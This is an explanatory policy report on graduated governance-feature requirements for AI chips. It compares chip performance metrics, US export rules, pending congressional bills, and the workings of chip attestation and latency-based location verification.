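# Graduated governance-feature requirements for AI chips of different performance

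## Performance tiers and the features a chip can carry

Under a graduated governance-feature requirement, mid-range AI chips must carry a few governance features and more powerful chips must carry more. Governance features are functions in a chip's hardware, software or firmware (the low-level code that runs the chip) that let an outside party check or limit where or how the chip operates. A regulator could instead set a single performance cutoff and require the same features on every chip above it.

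A single performance cutoff is simpler than a graduated requirement, but a low cutoff would require the same governance features on a university's modest chips as on those used to train the world's largest models, while a high one would exempt every chip below it. A graduated requirement tries to ensure that mid-range chips have at least a minimum set of inexpensive features. No country appears to have enacted one. US export rules do sort chips by performance, but their thresholds change which license an exporter needs and don't require changes to the chip itself. The rules do provide a ready-made way to measure chips.

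### What AI chips do, and why governments want to check them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally built to draw video game graphics. GPUs suit AI because the core of the work is multiplying matrices, and a GPU can do many multiplications at once (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). In 2017, Nvidia, the leading designer, added specialized units to its chips, each of which performed 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle.

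A single chip would take far too long to train a large model. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, has a rated peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. One H100 running at its rated peak would need roughly 3,200 years to perform that many operations. A hundred thousand H100s would need about twelve days, and somewhat longer in practice, since real training runs fall short of the rated peak. Developers do buy chips on this scale. In June 2025 the Colossus cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 of the later H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

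The chips must also exchange data constantly. Each one works on a slice of the model or the training data, and the chips must combine their results before any of them can move on to the next step, so slow links leave expensive processors idle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats fast connections between chips as a requirement for training the most advanced models, and as a possible point of control.

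Even if sellers check buyers beforehand, chips need checks after sale, mostly because sellers and officials lose track of them once they ship. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a reported case in which a smuggler got 2,400 AI chips into China through Malaysia. A Malaysian shell company bought the chips through a reseller and kept them in a data center there until inspectors had been fooled, and then the chips went to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to create, but investigators can need years to expose it and add it to the official blacklist. CNAS also argues that because officials cannot tell honest buyers from the rest, they apply export controls so broadly that many harmless users are restricted.

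The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, now considers certain chip exports to China case by case only if an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the laboratory may test a representative sample from each batch. Testing before shipment can establish how powerful a chip is, but not where it will be six months later.

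### Measuring a chip

The main US measure of a chip's computing power is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. Datasheets usually include that doubling already, so in practice one multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length, the number of bits in the larger of the two numbers being multiplied.

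The bit length matters because a chip can trade accuracy for speed. Multiplying 8-bit numbers takes less work than multiplying 16-bit numbers but usually produces more calculation errors. An H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying operations per second by bit length gives the same score for both. If a chip's number formats give different scores, the highest counts. If the chip contains several processing units, their scores are added together.

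There is one trap. Nvidia's recent chips can skip some of the work when at least two of every four values in a matrix are zero, a pattern known as structured sparsity, and this doubles the advertised peak. BIS counts only dense operations, those without the shortcut. NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, and *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) is one of the papers to point out that Nvidia's peak figures for the chip assume sparsity. Halving the number gives 1,979, which matches the entry in SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a table from a semiconductor research firm. So:

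- H100 at 8 bits: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- H100 at 16 bits: 989 × 16 = 15,824, the same apart from rounding
- H100 at 64 bits: 67 × 64 = 4,288, which is lower and so does not count

Multiplying the advertised figure instead would give about 31,700 and wrongly place the H100 above the threshold of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026.

The H20 is a cut-down version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16. Both figures work out to a TPP of 2,368, or about 2,400. A chart in *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), from the Japanese bank MUFG, also lists 2,400 for the H20. It lists 15,800 for the H200, which uses the same processor die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) as the H100.

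Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimeters. The area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which in practice means manufacturing processes of about 16 nanometers or below. It excludes stacks of memory packaged beside the processor. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the H100's die area as 814 mm², so its TPP of 15,832 gives a density of about 19.4. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a slightly larger die of 826 mm² and a TPP of 4,992, for a density of 6.0. Density thus roughly tripled in two years, the kind of change the measure is meant to capture. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is.

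Performance density is an imperfect proxy for manufacturing quality. If the H20 has the same 814 mm² die as related Nvidia chips, as seems likely, its density is about 2.9, less than half that of the older A100. The figure is low because Nvidia disabled much of the arithmetic hardware on the same kind of silicon, not because it used a worse manufacturing process.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory chips. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the chip and everything outside its package, including other AI chips. BIS counts interconnect bandwidth in both directions and over all connections, so the H100's 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink (Nvidia's own chip-to-chip link) and 128 over the standard PCIe connection add up to 1,028. SemiAnalysis gives 450 for NVLink, half of Nvidia's figure, evidently because it counts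 only one direction. A rule that limited interconnect bandwidth without specifying whether to count one direction or both would be ambiguous by a factor of two.

These measures can rank the same two chips in opposite orders. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but it has more memory bandwidth (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35) and the same 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that training needs both high TPP and high memory bandwidth, while memory bandwidth often matters more for inference (running a finished model). *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) puts the H20 more than 20 percent ahead of the H100 at inference with large language models. A regulator who sorts by TPP alone will therefore class the H20 as far weaker than the H100,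 even though it beats the H100 at inference, one of the two main jobs. That may be acceptable if the regulator is worried about training, but it looks like a serious error if the concern is large-scale use.

### A two-tier model

The simplest graduated requirement has two packages of features and one tier boundary, the technical value at which the heavier package applies instead of the lighter one. The version in the table is illustrative, and no government has enacted it. It shows the heavier package in full, but a milder version would require top-tier chips to have only one or two of the last three features.

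| Feature | Mid-tier chip | Top-tier chip | What it reveals or prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity and attestation | Yes | Yes | Reveals which chip is responding and which firmware it is running, so that one chip cannot pass for another. |
| Location verification | No | Yes | Reveals roughly where the chip is, or at least rules out places where it cannot be. |
| Usage metering | No | Yes | Reveals how much computation the chip has performed, in a form an outside party can trust. |
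| Interconnect restriction | No | Yes | Prevents the chip from exchanging data at full speed with chips outside an approved group. |

If the boundary between the middle and top tiers were set anywhere between a TPP of 2,400 and 15,800, the H20 would be a mid-tier chip and the H100 a top-tier one. Weaker chips, such as those in most laptops, would fall outside the scheme.

Device identity means a secret key unique to one chip, with a certificate that links the key to the manufacturer. Attestation is a statement signed with that key. Both are in the lower tier because they require the least and because most of the other features depend on them. To verify location, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals travel at a limited speed, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be, but only if the server knows which chip replied. A meter reading is of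 little use unless the chip that took it has signed it. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs for restricting interconnects. In one, chips check each other's cryptographic identities before they exchange data, and an authority can raise or lower the number of chips allowed to connect. The other fixes the group, or pod, in advance and allows only a slow connection to anything outside it.

Metering only records how much a chip is used. CNAS describes a stricter mechanism called offline licensing, where the chip uses up a license as it computes and slows down or stops when the license runs out. The table leaves out offline licensing because it makes use depend on permission.

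The gap between the tiers is wide. An official reading a mid-tier chip's attestation would learn little about whether the chip was in Ohio or Shenzhen, and nothing about what it had been computing.

### The case for grading, and two worries

The argument for graduated requirements is that the burden should match the risk. Governance features take time to design, need protection against tampering, disrupt operations, and could leak confidential information about a customer's work. O'Gara and colleagues argue that governance should concentrate on the developers of the most advanced models. There are only a handful of them, each spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and their systems raise the greatest concern about cyberattacks or biological weapons. Startups and academic researchers who use AI hardware are far more numerous and pose much less risk. A graduated requirement would put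 the most burdensome features on the chips that frontier developers buy and require little of other chips. Meeting the lighter requirements may take little extra work, since chips from the leading firms already have many of the security components involved. The H100, for example, shipped with a protected area that isolates a customer's data and code.

Strictly speaking, though, this argument is about buyers. A chip's performance is a proxy for its owner's size and intentions, so a small laboratory's eight H100s would need the full set of governance features, just as xAI's chips would.

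One worry about graduated requirements is that they add complexity. Two tiers mean two specifications to write and test, and every product must be classified correctly. Classification can already be difficult under the existing export rules. CSET called the October 2023 version "highly complex", and when its researchers tried to classify more than 100 chips, they could not calculate performance density for some of them because they could not find the die area. Those rules determine only whether a chip needs a license, while a graduated requirement would also determine which features it must contain.

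The other worry is that designers could build chips to fall just below a published boundary. Nvidia has done this legally with export thresholds. The H20, for example, has a TPP of 2,368, just under a threshold of 2,400. Under a graduated requirement, a designer who did this could offer customers a chip with no location checks, no meter and no limit on its connections.

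## Rules and proposals that sort chips or buyers into tiers

US export rules grade chips, and they also sort buyers by nationality and data centers by total computing power. These grades can affect how likely officials are to grant a license. The Chip Security Act, a pending measure, could lead to requirements for the chips themselves, but it does not grade them by performance.

### Two classes of controlled chip

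Since October 2023, BIS has divided 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips on the US list of controlled exports, into two main classes. A chip belongs to the upper class, 3A090.a, if it has a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The lower class, 3A090.b, covers other chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

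The October 2023 rules required a license to export upper-class data-center chips to China, and officials started from a presumption of denial. Exporters of lower-class chips could use a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. They had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping and could go ahead if BIS did not require a license. The lower class excludes gaming cards, and the few gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more, enough for the upper class, could also use the exception.

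The density test produces some odd results. Nvidia's L4, a small 72-watt card mostly for inference, has a TPP of about 1,940, less than the H20's 2,368. But the L4's die is only about 294 mm², which gives it a density of 6.6 and puts it in the upper class with the H100. The H20 falls in neither class. A graduated requirement that used these classes unchanged would require location verification on the L4 and nothing on the H20, even though the H20 also has far more memory bandwidth. The government dealt with the H20 separately in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip to China.

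### The January 2026 rule

Since January 15, 2026, the upper class has in effect had two levels for sales to China and Macau. BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips that reach either limit still face a presumption of denial.

BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below the limits, though the MI325X is close to them. Its TPP is about 20,900, based on the roughly 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second that AMD lists, and its listed memory bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second. A designer could not get under the bandwidth limit by moving memory out of the chip's package, because BIS counts that memory too.

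Getting a case-by-case review takes more than a chip below the limits. Among other things, the exporter must certify that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders because of the sale
- the total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau will be at most half of what US customers have received for use at home
- the chips are not for military or intelligence users, including users who would reach them remotely
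- the buyer has physical security and screens its own customers

If US customers had received 400,000 H200s, for example, Chinese customers could receive up to 200,000. The exporter must also list any cloud customers in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A cloud provider that uses the chips may not give model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to users not disclosed in the application, unless BIS authorizes it.

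Several of these conditions have the same purpose as governance features, since they concern who uses a chip and for what. But people carry them out through certificates and customer lists, so an H200 sold under such a license needs no functions beyond those of an H200 sold in the United States. Only direct exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review. The presumption of denial remains if a seller in a third country re-exports the same chip to China, or if an exporter sends it to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China.

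It is unclear how much trade the rule has opened up. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

### Grading whole data centers

The requirements of a more recent rule depend on the total computing power that a data center provides to certain customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, targets companies that cannot import chips but can rent them abroad. Exporters need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

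The threshold is 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, 330 B200s, or 4,500 of Nvidia's A30, an older data-center chip with a TPP of 2,640. Because the threshold applies to total TPP, a customer cannot avoid it just by renting many weaker chips. An operator also cannot avoid it by splitting the chips between several buildings that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve these customers from the rest.

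Data centers already above the threshold must get a license within 90 days. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

The same rule sorts buyers by country. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion (chips ending up with someone other than the approved buyer). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. That rule would have sorted all countries into tiers and capped how much computing power many of them could import.

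### "Covered" and "restricted" chips

Under a pending bill, Congress would write two grades of chip into law. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It borrows TPP and performance density from the export rules and adds bandwidth. A data-center chip is "covered" if 3A090 already applies to it or if it meets any of these tests:

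- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a sum of at least 1,700

A covered chip is also "restricted" if it has a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. For a chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, the first three tests in the list are enough to make it restricted.

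The table applies the existing export rules and the bill to five Nvidia chips. The values are calculated from published specifications, and the B200's density assumes two dies of about 800 mm² each.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Class under 3A090 | Below both January 2026 limits? | AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 1,940 | 6.6 | Upper | Yes | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Neither | Yes | Covered, through bandwidth alone |
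| A30 | 2,640 | 3.2 | Lower | Yes | Covered |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Upper | Yes | Covered |
| B200 | 36,000 | 22 | Upper | No | Restricted |

The bandwidth test captures the H20, which the TPP and density tests both miss. Under the rule for new chips, a chip launched in 2027 with a TPP of 5,000 would be restricted, while the H200, with three times the performance, would only be covered. This seems deliberate, because without the rule Nvidia could design a new chip for China with a TPP of 20,900, just under the 21,000 limit. The density limit of 21 serves a similar purpose for cut-down versions of existing chips. Half of a B200, sold as a single-die chip, would have a TPP of only about 18,000, but its density would still be about 22.

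The bill would require officials to refuse every license to send restricted chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or companies headquartered in those countries. Officials could license covered chips only if they sent the application and a set of certifications to two congressional committees at least 30 days beforehand. The bill would also cancel existing licenses for covered chips and block new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

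One of the certifications comes fairly close to requiring a governance feature. Officials would have to certify that each export has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer does not support a hostile country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. The bill does not require those mechanisms to be in the chip, so a contract with inspection rights might be enough.

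The bill would also sort buyers into tiers. A company designated as a "trusted United States person" could send covered chips to most other countries without a license, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. The company would have to meet security standards, undergo annual audits or make annual attestations, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Investors from countries of concern could own at most 10 percent of the company.

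These details come from the bill as introduced, and negotiators have since changed at least some of it. Faisal describes a version that would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, whereas the original ban had no end date. That version would also address remote access to chips in overseas data centers.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the bill closest to a mandate for governance features. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan proposed adding a version dated June 28 to the House defense bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to check reliably whether the chip has gone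 illegally to a destination of concern.

"Covered" here, unlike in the AI OVERWATCH Act, refers to products that the export rules already control, including chips under 3A090 and computers that contain them, plus anything functionally equivalent. Performance therefore helps decide whether a chip is covered but has no stated role after that. The Secretary may require mechanisms that vary "by geographical region and by party", in light of national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. An A30 and a B200 going to the same buyer in Malaysia could well face the same requirement, and two B200s going to different buyers might face different ones.

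The amendment does not forbid the Secretary from grading requirements by chip performance, and one could argue that the risk of diversion rises with performance because smugglers want powerful chips more. But region and party are the only kinds of variation the amendment expressly permits, so a company could readily argue that grading by performance is not allowed.

Nor does a chip security mechanism have to be in the chip. The amendment lists:

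- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, or another entity the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location verification, with a trusted server that exchanges timed signals with the chip's software or firmware
- other mechanisms that the Secretary finds convincing

The amendment's "attestations" are statements by people, whereas engineers use the word for signed messages from a chip. If the Secretary chose audits for some buyers, chips could satisfy the act with no new feature.

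In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticizes the audits in an earlier version of the bill, which a House committee passed in March. That version required periodic audits but did not require them to be random or at short notice, so a buyer could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the objection looks sound. It also applies to the June version, which requires only "periodic" audits. The Malaysian smuggling case that CNAS described shows how inspections can fail.

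The core requirement also became weaker between March and June, or at least more dependent on the Commerce Department. The March version called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June version, the Secretary must first consult industry, analyze the costs and send recommendations to Congress, and the requirement applies to the extent consistent with those recommendations. If the Secretary recommended little, the requirement could be light.

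The amendment also has a list of things that it does not direct the Secretary to do. It does not direct the Secretary to:

- require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a set area)
- mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware
- require mechanisms on exported chips that nobody designed or marketed for AI data centers
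- apply any requirement to chips in the United States

"Does not direct" is weaker than "forbids", so the Secretary may have some room to do these things by choice. Still, given the list, the act seems unlikely to support the full top-tier package. Location verification through software or firmware fits easily. An interconnect restriction probably counts as hindering functionality, because it limits what a chip can do. Usage metering fits poorly because the main requirement is about where chips end up, not how much computing they do there. The act would also require nothing of a chip that never leaves the United States, however powerful it was.

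Within two years of enactment, and then annually for three more years, the Secretary would assess whether the mechanisms need enhancements. The assessments would cover ways to prevent tampering and unauthorized use, along with their costs, their effect on performance, any new vulnerabilities they might create, and how much it would cost someone to defeat them on a large scale. The Secretary could then require enhanced mechanisms within two years of completing an assessment. If the act became law at the end of 2026, the first requirement would be due by the end of 2027, the first assessment by the end of 2028, and the resulting requirement could come as late as the end of 2030. Rehman objects to the long deadlines, but they are upper limits, so the department could move faster.

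If requirements were graded by export date, a chip exported in 2030 might need more governance features than the same model exported in 2028. This could suit designers, who need time to add features to new products, but it would do little about powerful chips that had already shipped.

The Secretary would also gain general powers, including the power to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Keeping this record requires a way to tell chips apart. A device identity provides that, among other things, but serial numbers and paperwork might be enough. The Secretary could waive any requirement after finding, among other things, that it unduly burdened American competitiveness, but would have to give Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before doing so.

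### Where the defense bill stands

Both acts now depend on the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Two days later, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* a move to add three export-control measures to the bill, namely both acts and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

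Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last important holdout. He first signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, citing Bloomberg, writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures in the defense bill and that negotiators could release the final text within days.

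As of December 4, none of this was law, and the June amendment and the AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced were earlier versions of a text that had not yet come out. The agreement among congressional leaders makes passage look likely. But negotiators have dropped chip provisions late before, as in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to have a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, taken out of that year's defense bill.

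The industry's position may have softened since. Chip companies opposed the Chip Security Act, although Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that its tracking requirements were feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarized by Newsroom America. On November 30 Nvidia announced its own requirement. Faisal reports that "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia has therefore also started to tie a governance feature to a tier, but it defines the tier by the customer's business and location, so a neocloud in the United States with the same chips is not covered.

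### Proposals closer to graduated features

In March 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that tied governance features to the quantity of chips exported, and withdrew it the same month. Under the draft, small buyers could get an exemption if they accepted monitoring and software to prevent their chips from being joined into large clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already asked for public comment in 2023 on limits to chip networking.

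The draft would have reversed a graduated requirement by placing the technical limits on the smallest buyers. This has some logic, because a government can negotiate with a company that wants 100,000 chips and inspect its data center. It can't do that for thousands of small customers, and a smuggler can pose as many of them. Software that stops chips from clustering makes small purchases less useful to anyone secretly collecting chips. But the largest buyers wouldn't have the software, which is a weakness if the aim is to watch the most powerful systems.

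CNAS comes closer to the two-tier model by suggesting limited mechanisms for consumer GPUs, which would give gaming cards lighter requirements than data-center chips. The boundary would depend on the chip's market, though, which is not quite the same as its performance. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285, slightly more than the A100's 4,992. A boundary based on TPP alone would treat the two as nearly equal or even put the gaming card in the higher tier. Sorting by market makes more sense if the worry is large training runs, because the A100 has much faster links to other chips.

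While the other schemes impose a mandate, a proposed "High Security" certification would offer larger export allowances for certified chips. Designers would decide whether the extra sales were worth the engineering, and they would probably start with their most powerful chips, because export limits affect those the most. The result could closely resemble a graduated requirement without any official having to choose a tier boundary.

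Buyers can be rewarded with a larger chip allowance only if an allowance already exists. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created one through national caps on computing power, but BIS has rescinded it. The January 2026 rule still has a 50 percent limit on sales to China, but China would be a hard place to start offering more chips as a reward. The Chip Security Act may offer a better opportunity. Under the June amendment, the Secretary's reports would include any recommendations for more flexible rules on which countries can receive chips with security mechanisms and, later, chips with enhanced mechanisms.

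## Identity, attestation and location verification

In the two-tier model, both mid-tier and top-tier chips need a secret key and a way to sign messages with it. Location verification uses the same key and signatures, and mainly adds a clock and some servers. The case for limiting it to top-tier chips is therefore the weakest among the three features that the model reserves for them.

### From the factory to the certificate check

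Attestation relies on public-key cryptography, which uses pairs of keys. Whoever has the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A chip with its own private key can therefore prove which chip it is without revealing the key.

Designs differ, but the usual sequence is:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a private key into the chip, often by setting tiny fuses that nobody can reset. Only a small security processor on the chip can read them. The manufacturer also signs a certificate that links the matching public key to that chip.
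2. When the chip powers on, it runs a short program that is permanently part of the silicon. The program checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and refuses to load firmware without a valid one, a process called secure boot. The chip also records a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the firmware it loads.
3. A verifier sends the chip a random number as a challenge. The verifier could be a customer, the manufacturer or a regulator.
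4. The chip puts the random number and the fingerprints into a report and signs it.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the public key in the chip's certificate, and checks that the manufacturer really issued the certificate and has not revoked it. It then compares the fingerprints with those of approved firmware.

The random number prevents replays. Without it, someone could record one valid report and keep resending it for years after the chip had moved to another country. Many designs also use the permanent key only to certify a second key that signs the reports, so that the permanent key is less exposed.

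A GPU usually has no internet connection of its own, so its host server relays the challenge to it and sends back the report. The server's owner, who may be the party the regulator suspects, can block or delay these messages but can't alter a report without invalidating its signature.

The scheme depends on keeping private keys secret. If someone extracted a chip's key, other hardware could pose as that chip. Chip designers built attestation mostly for cloud customers who wanted proof that a rented machine was running approved firmware before they sent it confidential data. Export enforcement is harder because a smuggler owns the chip and can tamper with it in private for as long as they like. The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer, which issues the certificates and decides which firmware counts as approved.

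### Which chips can attest

Nvidia's data-center chips have offered attestation since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The H20 uses Hopper silicon too, so it probably has the same attestation hardware. The later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations also support attestation.

Sources seem to conflict on whether Hopper GPUs support the attestation needed for location verification. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing a Tech Times report, says that Nvidia supports the attestation behind its Fleet Intelligence tool only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that H100s, which are Hopper GPUs, have already attested in a demonstration of location verification. The limit is probably in Nvidia's software support for the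 tool rather than the H100's hardware. If so, Nvidia could lift it with an update.

Nvidia's standard attestation tools do not appear to cover some of its older and cheaper lines, including the A100, the A30, the L4 and its gaming cards. Some older or cheaper products do have secure boot, such as the L40S, a data-center card from the same generation as the RTX 4090. But secure boot only stops the chip from loading unapproved firmware, and doesn't give an outsider any way to check the firmware.

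AMD advertises trusted firmware and hardware integrity checks for its MI350 series. Alphabet already tracks the location of its Tensor chips across its data centers to guard against theft, according to two sources cited by Reuters (summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Alphabet's task is easier than a regulator's would be, because it is checking its own property in its own buildings.

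Whether a chip can meet a graduated attestation requirement seems to depend more on the age of its design than on its performance. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has a TPP of only about 8,000, roughly half the H100's, but it supports attestation because its design is recent. The A100, weaker still, would be in the same middle tier and would probably fail the requirement. A firmware update can enable a key that is already in the chip but can't add a missing one. Limiting the mandate to newly designed chips would avoid most of these failures but would exclude older chips that are still on sale.

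### What identity tells a regulator

Chip identities are most useful if someone keeps a list of them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a central chip registry. Each entry might hold a chip's unique identifier, the company that bought it and the country where that company installed it. Officials could use the registry to notice one buyer accumulating many chips.

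IAPS compares this to the way mobile networks handle stolen phones. Every phone sends a unique number to the network when it registers, and the network rejects the phone if that number is on a blocklist of phones their owners have reported stolen. The comparison has an important limit, because a phone that can't reach a network is nearly useless, while an AI chip can train a model for months in a building with no outside connection.

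Identity does help when officials find a chip. Erich Grunewald, an IAPS researcher, told Transformer that smugglers usually relabel chips before they go to China. A new label doesn't change a key in the silicon. An investigator who bought one of the H100s that vendors have openly sold in a Shenzhen market could power it on, request an attestation and look up the first buyer in the registry. The trail might end at a shell company that no longer exists, but officials would at least know which reseller had supplied it.

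Attestation would also make inspections harder to fool. An inspector could confirm, by having each chip sign a fresh challenge, that these were the real chips and not dummies or someone else's. A serial number on a sticker isn't enough to establish this. But the chips could still go to China after the inspection, as they did in the Malaysian case CNAS described.

A registry could also expose copied keys. If servers in Frankfurt and Singapore receive valid replies from the "same" chip at the same moment, each within a couple of milliseconds, then someone has copied its key. This check works only if both copies answer, so it would miss a smuggler who copied a key and kept one copy offline.

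Officials cannot learn from a chip's identity alone why it is not communicating. The chip might be in a warehouse, broken, in a laboratory that keeps its computers offline for security, or in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Even if all of those chips had had identities in a registry, officials would not have known which chips in the registry to look for.

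### Timing the reply

Satellite positioning is poorly suited to verifying where AI chips are. The signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, and IAPS estimates that faking them can cost as little as $200. Methods that use nearby cell towers or Wi-Fi routers can be accurate to between 50 and 500 meters in cities, but they rely on insecure infrastructure and usually need an antenna.

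IAPS prefers to verify location by timing the chip's replies to trusted "landmark" servers, a method that AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also describes. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019), which predates the debate about AI chips, describes two techniques that use measured delays to check whether an internet user or a server is inside a given region.

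The calculation is short. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so:

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds and the verifier allows no time for processing, the signal can have traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Light in ordinary glass fiber travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 kilometers.

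The fiber figure is tighter, but it assumes the signal travels through ordinary fiber. Radio links and some newer kinds of fiber carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, so a cautious regulator would use 1,500 kilometers. Many location methods estimate distance from the usual speed of internet traffic, including the delays at each router. IAPS warns that an adversary with private, uncongested fiber could communicate faster than that. The light-speed limit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on traffic conditions.

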